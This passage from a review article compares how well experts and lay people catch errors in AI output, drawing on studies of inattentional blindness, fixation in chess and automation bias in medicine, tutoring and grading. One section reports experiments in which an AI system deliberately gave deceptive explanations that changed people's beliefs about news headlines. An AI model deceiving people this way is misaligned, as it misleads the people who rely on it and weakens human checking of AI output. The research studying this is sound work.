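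Radiologists can also miss things that matter to the patient. In another study in the same review, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Two thirds failed to report the mass and 30% the lymph nodes. Years of experience did not predict who noticed them.

### Fingerprint analysts and the large gorilla

Novices noticed more than experts in one fingerprint experiment. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) compared 40 analysts from Australian forensic agencies, 10 of them trainees, with 40 untrained people from a university community. Participants judged whether each of six pairs of prints matched, thinking aloud and taking as long as they liked. One print in the last pair contained the outline of a gorilla.

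For half of each group, the gorilla was one centimeter tall and near the edge of the print, where the ridges were smudged or unremarkable. For the other half, it filled nearly the whole print, and its shape came from thickened ridges like those a finger leaves when it presses harder. Analysts learn to ignore such thickening because pressure varies widely between prints of the same finger.

| | Analysts | Novices |
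|---|---|---|
| Noticed the small gorilla | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Noticed the large gorilla | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Correct decisions about matches | 93% | 69% |
| False matches | 0% | 24.6% |
| True matches missed | 14.2% | 34.2% |
| Average time on the last pair | 108 seconds | 55 seconds |

The difference was statistically significant for the large gorilla but not for the small one. The analysts were also much better at the job itself, and they missed the large gorilla despite spending about twice as long on the prints.

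The analysts were on average 21 years older than the novices, and inattentional blindness may increase with age. The analysts may also have taken the matching task more seriously. But Robson and Tangen point out that age or motivation should have made the analysts more likely than the novices to miss either gorilla, and the analysts were, if anything, more likely to notice the small one. A further test confirmed that the gap between the groups depended on which gorilla was shown.

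The result is more sensitive to the scoring method. Robson and Tangen counted people as having noticed the gorilla if they mentioned it while comparing the prints or in reply to up to three later questions, the last of which asked whether they had seen a gorilla. If only mentions during the comparison count, the groups do not differ significantly for either gorilla. Robson and Tangen prefer the lenient scoring because everyone who claimed to have seen the gorilla could describe it and say where it was. That is reasonable in a study of perception, but the strict scoring is more relevant to a review panel, because an oddity that a reviewer sees but never mentions does not get corrected.

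The gorilla also had no bearing on whether the prints matched, so missing it did no harm. Robson and Tangen attribute the misses to the analysts' skill, not to a defect in it. The novices noticed the gorilla more often, but this would have been useful only if the thickened ridges had been a sign of something, such as tampering.

### The average across 14 comparisons

A single experiment with 20 people per group can easily mislead. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 earlier comparisons of more and less experienced people, with 1,153 participants in all. The unexpected object was missed by 62% of the novices and 56% of the experts.

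Ekelund and colleagues summarized the difference as an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (experts who noticed / experts who missed) / (novices who noticed / novices who missed)

The weighted average odds ratio was 1.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 2.28. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a value above 1 means that experts noticed more often. If 38% of novices notice something, a ratio of 1.33 means that about 45% of experts do, with a confidence interval from 32% to 58%.

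Since the interval includes 1, the data do not show whether experts notice more than novices on average. Experts could be slightly worse, equal, or a good deal better, and the 14 comparisons are too small and too varied to determine which. Ekelund and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an odds ratio of 1.33 would take more than 1,000 people in a single study, while the median study had 73.

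The confidence interval is for the average effect, and the effect in individual situations can differ widely from it. The meta-analysis gives a prediction interval of 0.26 to 6.76 for the true effect in a new study. If 38% of novices notice, as before, that range corresponds to between 14% and 81% of experts noticing. Robson and Tangen's experiment came out after the meta-analysis, and the odds ratio for their large gorilla works out to about 0.14, which is below the prediction interval. Their result is therefore unusual, although an odds ratio from 40 people is very imprecise.

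Some of the comparisons that Ekelund and colleagues collected show how much the situation matters:

| More and less experienced group | Unexpected item | More experienced who noticed | Less experienced who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers and trainees | Gun on a car's dashboard | 67% of 75 | 42% of 100 |
| Paramedics with special driver training and ordinary drivers | Pedestrian in a street scene | 55% of 65 | 42% of 95 |
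| Paramedics with special driver training and ordinary drivers | Garbage bin in a street scene | 0% of 32 | 19% of 37 |
| Nurses with at least two years on a ward and newer nurses | Signs that a simulated patient was getting worse | 48% of 21 | 84% of 19 |
| Anesthesiologists and medical students | Head movement or leaking catheter during simulated surgery | 32% of 31 | 61% of 46 |

Ekelund and colleagues tested whether experts have a greater advantage in noticing an unexpected item when it belongs to their field, as a gun does for the police. The advantage was instead larger for items unrelated to their field (an odds ratio of 2.10, against 1.13 for relevant items), but only five comparisons used unrelated items, and Ekelund and colleagues warn against reading much into the difference.

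### When a familiar solution hides a better one

A reviewer can also miss something because a good answer has already come to mind. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. In Luchins's original experiments, people learned a method for measuring out water with jugs. Many of them then failed at an easy problem that the method could not solve, while nearly everyone who had not learned the method solved it.

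Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested whether a familiar solution keeps strong chess players from seeing a better one. White could win in five moves with the "smothered mate", a sequence that every good player knows, or in three moves with a less familiar sequence. They asked players to find the shortest win and gave them unlimited time. Players who failed then saw a second version, in which one black bishop had been moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked but the shorter win still did. Weaker players saw only this second version.

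| Players | Standard deviations above the average rating | Found the short win when the familiar one was also possible | Found the short win when it was the only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100% | – |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

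Everyone in the stronger group could find the short win, but most missed it once they had seen the smothered mate. The familiar solution reduced their performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker, who would normally almost never beat them.

The effect got weaker as players got stronger, and the Grand Masters did not show it in this position. Four other positions showed the same trend. In these, 92% of International Masters and Grand Masters chose the best move, compared with 69% of Masters and 35% of Candidate Masters. Bilalić and colleagues also gave the position with two solutions to some players below Candidate Master level, and none of them found the solution the experts had overlooked. A beginner who has never heard of the smothered mate isn't fixated on it, but doesn't know enough to find the alternative.

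All of the players said they had looked for a shorter win after spotting the familiar one. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a later experiment that tracked the eyes of Candidate Masters who said the same. Their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate while they believed they were searching for something else. Asking an expert reviewer to look again may therefore achieve less than the reviewer thinks.

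The researchers showed both solutions to 12 other strong players, who predicted that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, but none had. These 12 players already knew the answer, so the curse of knowledge may have made the shorter win look easier to find than it was.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave 17 experts and 17 unrated club players positions in which a familiar move was either good but second-best, or a blunder. Eight people in each group chose the familiar move when it was second-best. None of the experts chose it when it was a blunder, and most of the club players avoided it too.

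If reviewing is similar, an expert who recognizes the standard explanation in an AI answer may not notice that a simpler or more suitable one exists, but will probably still notice if the standard explanation is wrong. That weakness is fairly mild, but a further experiment by Bilalić and colleagues suggests a more worrying possibility. The players knew that a certain plan fails when a bishop stands on a particular square. They then saw a position in which the bishop was on that square but another change had made the plan work again. Four of five Grand Masters found the plan, but none of the seven Masters and Candidate Masters did. Most players considered the plan and rejected it. An expert reviewer could similarly raise a false alarm by rejecting unusual but correct reasoning.

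### Where experts lose their advantage

These studies suggest that experts lose their advantage when an anomaly is part of something their training taught them to ignore. Fingerprint analysts learn to ignore the effects of heavy pressure, and they missed a gorilla formed by those effects. Drivers with special training learn which objects on a street pose no danger, which would explain why the paramedics noticed pedestrians better than ordinary drivers did but garbage bins worse. The gorilla in a lung scan is different because, although it has nothing to do with radiology, radiologists have not practiced ignoring dark shapes of that size in a lung.

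There is also evidence against this idea. One of Robson and Tangen's three competing hypotheses was that analysts would also overlook the small gorilla, because it stood in a part of the print that they usually find uninformative, but they didn't. The idea also doesn't explain the results for the nurses and anesthesiologists, whose training had certainly not taught them to disregard a patient in trouble. Perhaps the experienced nurses settled early on a diagnosis, as the chess players settled on the smothered mate, but that is a guess.

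Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, asked 84 soldiers who regularly monitored camera footage and 87 civilians to report suspicious behavior in a video of a bicycle theft and a drug deal. In one version, a woman left a parcel in the background, and 55% of viewers missed her. In another, she wore a pirate costume and left nothing, and 79% missed her. What people were looking for affected what they saw, but the soldiers' experience made little difference in either version.

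Once experts have missed an error, it is also easy to decide that they must have learned to ignore it. In a proper test, researchers would ask specialists in advance which parts of an explanation they skim, then plant errors both there and elsewhere. If learned inattention explains the misses, non-experts should do relatively better in the skimmed parts, though they might still catch fewer errors than the experts overall.

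### From pictures to text

The comparison between fingerprints and AI explanations is limited. People usually read a text in order, so a reviewer is less likely to pass over a whole region. An error in an explanation also matters to the reviewer's task, whereas the gorilla was deliberately irrelevant. And reviewers know there may be errors, so most errors are not "unexpected" as Hults and colleagues use the term. Inattentional blindness more plausibly explains misses when a reviewer is checking for one kind of flaw and the text contains another, as when scientists checking the content of AI answers overlooked invented references.

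In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) tested whether something similar happens with text. They gave 90 physicians, most of them residents, four written radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe the abnormalities and suggest what to do next. They did not tell the participants that one report contained an out-of-place sentence. For 46 of them, the sentence reported a normal eye examination in the middle of a passage about bones and the spine. For the other 44, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* that warned them not to blink.

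Three quarters of the physicians noticed the television quote, but only 22% noticed the eye examination. The true rates may be higher, because Kates and colleagues did not ask directly about the misplaced sentence, and some physicians may have noticed it without writing that down. Senior physicians noticed a misplaced sentence more often than residents (61% against 43%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

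Doctors learn to skim text like the eye examination, since a normal finding seldom changes what they do next. AI errors are usually more like this sentence than the television quote, because AI systems write in the language of the field. But Kates and colleagues did not test lay readers, who might wonder why a passage about the spine mentions eyes, or might find the whole report so strange that nothing in particular stood out. Giving lay readers the same reports would be cheap, and would address the question much more directly than another gorilla experiment.

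Some older studies of reading compared people with more and less knowledge. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, describes an experiment in which people who knew little about baseball remembered more of the irrelevant details in an account of a game than people who knew a lot. In another, baseball experts were worse than novices at recognizing the exact sentences they had read, and more often picked a paraphrase or something the text only implied. A reader who remembers the meaning but not the wording could plausibly miss a misleading phrase, or a term whose definition shifts between paragraphs. However, these experiments tested memory after reading, whereas a reviewer can check the wording again if something prompts them to.

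Wiley also mentions a study of accountants in which the task was closer to checking an explanation. Participants read about a tax law that disallowed certain standard business deductions, and the expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply it correctly. The new rule contradicted what the experts were used to doing. An accountant who checks AI tax advice soon after a change in the law might likewise approve a deduction that is no longer allowed, while a novice who compares the advice with the new rule line by line could catch the error.

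## Experiments that give experts and non-experts wrong AI advice

The gorilla and chess experiments test what people notice when nobody has told them the answer. But someone who checks AI output has usually already read the AI's answer, and may accept it for that reason. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving enough weight to contrary evidence. Researchers measure it by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and some of their experiments compare people who know the subject with people who don't.

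In most of these experiments, people can see the AI's answer while they answer a question. Rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit, following it as a miss, and rejecting correct advice as a false alarm.

### Lay people and physicians diagnosing skin conditions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) is the most direct comparison of lay people and doctors. The researchers asked 623 lay people whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs twice, with and without help from an AI system that was right about ten and wrong about two.

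Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction, similar photographs, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. The table shows the change in lay participants' accuracy in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
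| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations led to the largest gains and the largest losses. But most of the loss came from the prediction itself, since lay people lost nearly 15 points when they saw it without an explanation. After adjusting for age and other characteristics, Xu and colleagues estimate that a written explanation increased the loss by about 5 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

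Written explanations also raised overall accuracy the most, by 7.7 points, because the AI was usually right. If the gains and losses in the table stayed the same but the AI's accuracy fell to about 61%, lay people with written explanations would do no better than those working alone.

The explanations seldom described features that weren't there, and more often applied a vague criterion to a feature that was only partly present. For one harmless but irregular mole, the explanation was that its two halves did not match, a recognized warning sign of melanoma. This flaw is external because nothing in the sentence shows that it led to the wrong diagnosis.

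The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of looking at photographs of many different skin conditions and typing in up to three possible diagnoses. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI help and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that physicians catch errors lay people miss, because the two groups did different tasks. An accuracy of 11.5% can't fall by 21 points. Lay people had only two options, so rejecting a wrong answer automatically made them right. A physician could replace one wrong diagnosis with the AI's equally wrong one without changing the accuracy score.

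Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they answered correctly only when the AI did. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13). This comparison is fairer, but someone who ignored the AI's wrong diagnoses and gave different wrong ones would also count as deferential. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how much dermatology participants knew rather than how well they resisted bad advice.

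In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's account that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while non-experts use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible and fits the finding that lay people who did worst alone deferred most. But people who are bad at a task are also less likely to be right about the AI's two failures on their own, so some of that relationship follows from how deference is defined.

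Other studies have found doctors more easily misled by AI advice. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with AI advice, and written explanations led them to rely on it too much. Michigan Engineering describes a study in which clinicians performed much worse with advice from a biased AI system. Explanations showed that the system was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help the clinicians regain their accuracy. The clinicians presumably knew enough to recognize such features as irrelevant but, like Cantor and Marsh's graduate students, did not always apply what they knew.

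### The same people with and without the relevant knowledge

Lay people and physicians differ in many ways besides medical knowledge. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, avoided these other differences by testing the same people on a familiar subject and an unfamiliar one. They showed 96 native English speakers handwritten numerals that an AI system had labeled. Half were the numerals used in English, and half were in Kannada, a script from southern India.

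Each set contained 12 correct labels and 9 wrong ones. Participants first saw a standard version of every numeral to compare the handwriting with. Each label came with three similar images from the AI's training data as an explanation. Participants rated their agreement with each label on a five-point scale.

| | Familiar numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels identified as wrong | 77% | 43% |
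| Right labels identified as wrong | 0.3% | 10% |
| d′ calculated from these rates | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Knowledge reduced both misses and false alarms. The rates seem to leave out midpoint ratings, so they overstate how often people reached a verdict, particularly for Kannada, where average ratings were closer to the middle. But the difference in d′ is too large for this to matter much.

People spent about 15 seconds on a wrong label in either script, so they were not rushing through the unfamiliar numerals. They still missed more than half of the errors they gave a verdict on. The standard versions had shown them what a Kannada numeral should look like, but not how much a handwritten numeral can vary before it becomes a different one.

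This limits what a non-expert can achieve by looking things up. Wineburg and McGrew's fact checkers needed to find out who ran a website, which they could do with a search. Judging whether a mole is uneven enough to be worrying takes experience with many examples, which a reference page may not replace.

### Stronger and weaker medical students

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for differences among people with similar training. They recruited 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a hospital in Wuhan. The students each worked through 15 multiple-choice cases and together made 3,855 decisions.

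For each case, students divided 100% among five possible answers before and after seeing advice from ChatGPT-4o. Some students also saw an explanation of the advice. The AI was right in 73% of cases. Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy as the percentage a student placed on the right answer, and paid students in a way that rewarded honest estimates.

Explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when it was wrong. Another draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, so the exact sizes are uncertain. In both drafts, explanations made the AI's advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

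The study is best known for the claim that explanations harm competent people most. Khanna and colleagues split the students at the median in two ways, by how accurate their first answers were and by how confident they were in them. These are the results for each group when the AI was wrong, along with the net effect over all cases:

| Students | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change | Net change over all cases |
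|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger and confident | 18.4% | 12.5% | −5.9 | +2.3 |
| Stronger but unsure | 22.4% | 10.0% | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Weaker but confident | 8.6% | 4.9% | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Weaker and unsure | 10.6% | 7.6% | −3.0 | +2.7 |

The paper calls students who were stronger but unsure "humble experts" and those who were weaker but confident "overconfident novices". Both groups were students, so the results don't compare experts with novices in the usual sense.

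The 12.4-point loss is the difference between stronger students who saw an explanation and similar students who did not. When the AI erred, the stronger students who saw an explanation still put 10.0% on the right answer, more than either group of weaker students did. The weaker students lost less partly because they were already following the AI's mistakes without an explanation.

It isn't certain that the stronger students lost more. In an exploratory subgroup analysis, Khanna and colleagues tested whether explanations did more harm to stronger students when the AI was wrong. The estimated extra loss was 9.3 points, with a standard error of 6.3, and was not statistically significant.

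The weaker but confident students gained most because explanations persuaded them to accept correct advice. With explanations, their accuracy works out at about 72% over all cases, slightly above the 69% or 70% of the stronger but unsure students. That difference might matter to someone choosing who should make diagnoses with this AI system, but it is not evidence that the weaker students are good checkers, since they were the worst group at rejecting wrong advice.

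Khanna and colleagues also varied the form of the advice. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw probabilities, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with a single recommendation and 6.6 points with probabilities. Khanna and colleagues conclude that expressing uncertainty made the problem worse. Yet the group with the larger loss was again more accurate. Students who saw probabilities and an explanation had an accuracy of 11.6%, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single recommendation and an explanation.

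Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so asking how sure they were would not have revealed which explanations had misled them.

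### When following wrong advice is reasonable

People can follow wrong advice without giving it too much weight. The students in Khanna and colleagues' study were right less often than the AI, so they had good reason to listen to it. To test whether they listened too much, the researchers compared their answers with those given by Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability on new evidence.

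Suppose a student thinks the answer that the AI recommends has probability p. If the AI is right 73% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other four options, the new probability should be

0.73p / [0.73p + (1 − p) × 0.27 / 4]

A student who starts at 30% should therefore move to about 82%. If the AI turns out to be wrong, correct reasoning will have led the student to a bad prediction.

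Khanna and colleagues then worked backwards from each student's change of mind to the AI accuracy that would justify it. In their example, a student moves from 30% to 85%, and they say this student is treating the AI as 85% accurate. Their own formula gives about 77%, so the student is only slightly too trusting.

On average, students who saw explanations updated their beliefs as if the AI were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 84% and 76%. The students overestimated the AI's accuracy, and explanations made this worse, but the overestimate was modest when the advice was wrong. Most of the harm came about because a sensible person who relies on an AI that is usually right will sometimes believe something false.

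Reducing automation bias alone would therefore not make people good at catching errors. A checker who trusts the AI's advice exactly as much as its accuracy warrants will still accept many of its mistakes, unless the checker has knowledge the AI lacks or can see a flaw in its reasoning.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

People may also find errors more easily if they reach their own answer before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested this with lay people and physicians. Half of each group made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's output and answered again. The other half saw the AI's output from the start, then reconsidered their diagnosis with the output hidden.

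Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that lay people and physicians both deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first, and that the researchers had not expected such a clear effect in physicians. The share of lay people who deferred was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when they saw the AI's answer first, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians with written explanations, the share was 19 points higher, but the 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, so that difference is about four people.

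The preprint also reports worse outcomes for both groups when they saw wrong advice first. However, the order made no significant difference to either group's final accuracy over all 12 cases. Since wrong advice was rare in the experiment, averaging over all the cases could easily have obscured a real effect on catching errors.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't offer much protection by itself. All the students in Khanna and colleagues' study answered first. Among those whose first answer was right, the average probability they gave that answer fell to 36% after wrong advice without an explanation, and to 21% after wrong advice with one.

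The method is also limited for non-experts because they need some way of reaching an answer themselves. A lay reader of the letter to the breast cancer patient can add 3 and 8 before looking at the AI's total, but would have to guess which protein tamoxifen blocks.

### A grading mistake in plain view

Most of the errors in these experiments are external flaws, so it's unsurprising that knowledge helps people catch them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used a mistake that people could spot without special knowledge. They showed teachers a student's work with an inaccurate score and asked them to revise the score.

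According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers from across Greece took part. In the harsh version, ticks showed that the student had solved four of five parts, worth eight points, but the score was five. This was an internal flaw, because a teacher could find it by comparing the score with the ticks. In the lenient version, the score was too high. Some teachers read that another person had given the score, and others read that an AI system had.

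The researchers measured how far each score remained from the correct one after teachers revised it. For harsh scores, this gap was on average 22% larger when the label attributed the score to an AI system rather than a colleague. For lenient scores, the label made no detectable difference.

The label mattered only for harsh scores, which a general tendency to trust machines can't easily explain. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers who saw a harsh AI score attributed more ability and responsibility to the algorithm, and that these attributions accounted for over half of the label's effect. A strict grader may seem more competent. However, the experiment varied the labels and scores, not what teachers thought of the algorithm, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

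Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate qualifications and those confident with technology were least likely to challenge a harsh AI score. More education apparently did not make teachers more willing to challenge the AI, but a postgraduate degree is not the same as skill in grading, and these teachers may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to education.

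This experiment is the closest parallel so far to an oncologist missing the miscounted lymph nodes. Professionals left an elementary mistake partly uncorrected, and they corrected less of it when they believed a machine had made it. Goulas and colleagues tested no lay people, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would do better. A parent or an accountant might have corrected the score at once, or assumed that a teacher's grading scheme had some rule they didn't know about.

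Goulas and colleagues could not measure false alarms either, because every score in the experiment was wrong.

### Rejecting good advice is not the same as catching bad advice

Experts sometimes do worse with AI because they reject correct advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from an online research platform. After a short lesson on effective praise, participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort instead of saying "good job".

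The researchers used advice from GPT-4 and arranged for it to be right 80% of the time. Participants had no advice in one condition, and in the other four they saw the advice alone or with different kinds of explanation. Across all five conditions, the non-tutors were right 74.7% of the time and the tutors 71.2%. The two groups did not differ significantly without advice.

It would be easy to conclude that the non-tutors were better at working with AI, or even at checking it. Averaging over the four conditions with advice gives a different picture:

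| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice (hits) | 30% | 20% |
| Rejected right advice (false alarms) | 18% | 11% |
| d′ calculated from these rates | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The tutors caught more of the AI's mistakes and also rejected more of its good advice. By this calculation, the two groups were equally poor at telling right advice from wrong, but differed in how readily they disagreed with the AI. Since the AI was right four times out of five, the people who disagreed less often scored higher.

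Anyone who followed the advice every time would have scored 80%, higher than either group, without catching any of the AI's mistakes. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a checker. A school that wants correct verdicts on praise could use the AI alone, but to find out when the AI is wrong, it needs someone with a higher d′ than either group had.

The tutors were 22 years old on average and not very experienced, and two senior tutors and a learning scientist decided the correct answers. More experienced tutors might have had a clearer advantage. The cases the AI got wrong were also hard for people. Without advice, both groups got just over half of them wrong. With wrong advice, the tutors got 70% of them wrong and the non-tutors 80%.

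*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance. Someone who gives AI advice too little weight will reject some wrong advice without noticing the error.

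Such discounting probably doesn't explain the results for Xu and colleagues' physicians, whose accuracy nearly tripled with the AI's help. But an experiment that reports only that experts followed wrong advice less often doesn't show that they recognized the errors, because they may have followed right advice less often too.

### Wrong explanations of right answers

An AI system can also give a right answer and explain it badly. A reviewer checking the explanation may then think it is sound because the answer is correct.

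Morrison and colleagues asked people to identify birds with the help of an AI system whose explanations were sometimes wrong. Incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, especially among people who knew little about birds, according to Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. This is one of the few experiments that both varied the explanations and compared people by expertise, and the experts did better.

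Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, tested only lay people, asking 160 Americans to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. In one group, the AI's answers came with explanations that described a different style. For example, an explanation of a Georgian building emphasized its strong vertical lines and geometric forms, which are typical of Art Deco. Participants could open a description of each style at any time, so they could have spotted the mismatch.

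When the AI's advice was right, participants were accurate 86% of the time with incorrect explanations, 92% with correct explanations, and 88% with none. Most participants therefore accepted the right answer despite the bad explanation. The researchers did not ask them to flag incorrect explanations, so nobody knows how many noticed the problem and ignored it.

Spitzer and colleagues also report that wrong explanations harmed people's learning, but the evidence for lasting harm is thin. On a later test without AI, people who had seen incorrect explanations scored 63%, against 72% for those who had seen correct ones. But the second group had already scored higher before seeing any explanations, by 59% to 52%. The first group improved by about 11 points and the second by about 14, and the difference in improvement was not statistically significant.

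To test explanations that were only partly wrong, Baer and colleagues showed 200 people graphs with highlighted regions that supposedly revealed what an AI system had used to classify them, and asked participants to predict the system's decisions. Their predictions got worse when only 70% of the highlighting was in the right place, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Some people predicted the decisions well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the system had used. A reviewer can likewise reach the right verdict without understanding the explanation, and might then approve a false account of why the answer is right.

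Chen and colleagues mention an earlier study in which most participants who saw a correct AI decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the system. Participants were more likely to question the decision when a written explanation conflicted with a visual one. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing which side is right, so contradictions may be among the more promising flaws for non-experts to look for.

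### Faulty logic

Research on misinformation provides some of the best evidence that lay people respond to an internal flaw. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 589 people news headlines and an AI system's verdict on whether they were true. Some verdicts were honest and others deceptive, and some came with explanations.

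Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. They also increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than a wrong verdict alone did. But participants found logically invalid explanations less credible, which weakened the deception.

An explanation is logically invalid if the AI's verdict would not follow from it even if it were true. Suppose an AI system says that a headline about a new vaccine is false because the newspaper has existed since 1851. The newspaper may be that old, but its age doesn't make the headline false. A reader can see this without knowing any medicine or checking any facts.

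An earlier preprint with 1,192 participants, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), found that cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning one's first intuition, did not necessarily protect people from deceptive explanations. The validity of the argument did matter, however. This fits the view that non-experts need a visible flaw to catch an error, and that being careful is not enough when they have no way to assess a false claim.

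Three things limit what this means for reviewing AI answers. We can't tell from lower average credibility how many individuals would have flagged an explanation as invalid. A bad argument can also support a true conclusion, so readers who reject a verdict on a headline because of its reasoning will sometimes be wrong. Finally, Danry and colleagues did not compare lay people with experts. Weisberg and colleagues' experiment with circular explanations suggests that lay people are worse at spotting bad reasoning when it contains technical language, as it would in most subjects where people want an expert's opinion.

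The optimistic reading may not hold even for plain logic. Baer and colleagues mention a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which explanations that did not fit the AI's advice misled people solving logic puzzles, although the participants could in principle have checked every step themselves.

### How the experiments compare

In every experiment that gave both groups the same task and the same wrong advice, the people with more knowledge rejected more of that advice. But nearly all of those errors took knowledge to recognize. The experiments in which the advice had internal flaws, such as a miscalculated score or an invalid argument, each tested only one of the two groups.

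| Study | Groups | Kind of flaw | Who did better when the AI was wrong | False alarms measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, main comparison | Lay people and physicians, on different tasks | External | Physicians held steady, but had little accuracy to lose | Partly, through accuracy when the AI was right |
| Xu and colleagues, same task | Physicians and medical students | External | Physicians, by a measure that mixes deference with lack of knowledge | Partly, through accuracy when the AI was right |
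| Ford and Keane | The same people on familiar and unfamiliar numerals | External | People judging familiar numerals | Yes |
| Khanna and colleagues | Stronger and weaker medical students | External | Stronger students, with or without explanations | Partly, through accuracy when the AI was right |
| Goulas and colleagues | Teachers only | Internal | No comparison | No, since every score was wrong |
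| Chen and colleagues | Tutors and non-tutors | External | Tutors rejected more wrong advice, but with no higher d′ | Yes |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Lay people only | Explanation of the wrong style, checkable against a description | Not tested, since the advice was right | Only for advice, not for explanations |
| Danry and colleagues | Lay people only | Internal (invalid logic) | No comparison | Not for flagging explanations, which people rated for credibility |

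## Comparisons of expert and lay ratings of AI-written text

An AI system's classification of a mole or a numeral is either right or wrong, so researchers can score experts and lay people against the same answers. Counseling replies and news summaries have no such answer key, so researchers who study longer AI-written texts usually ask experts and lay people to rate or label the same texts, then treat the experts' labels as the truth.

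### The expert's label as the answer key

Using expert labels as the answer key measures how closely lay people agree with experts, not how many flaws each group finds. Suppose an oncologist reading a letter to a breast cancer patient catches an error about tamoxifen but misses a miscount of lymph nodes, while an accountant does the opposite. If the oncologist's labels are the key, the accountant is scored with one miss and one false alarm and the oncologist gets a perfect score, even though each found one flaw and missed one.

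Some studies leave out non-experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) compares models only with expert labels because crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks, might not label specialized texts well enough. This assumption is reasonable for external flaws, but the study could not test it.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) measures an expert against crowd workers, the reverse of the usual design. The crowd workers labeled TikTok content as anti-immigrant or not, and their majority label was the standard. An expert then relabeled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with the majority label on 88% of them. Of the 14 disagreements, 11 were on items that had also divided the crowd workers. Whether the 14 count as errors by the expert or by the crowd depends on whose labels are the standard, and the figures don't show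 who was right.

### Counseling replies from GPT-2 to GPT-5.6

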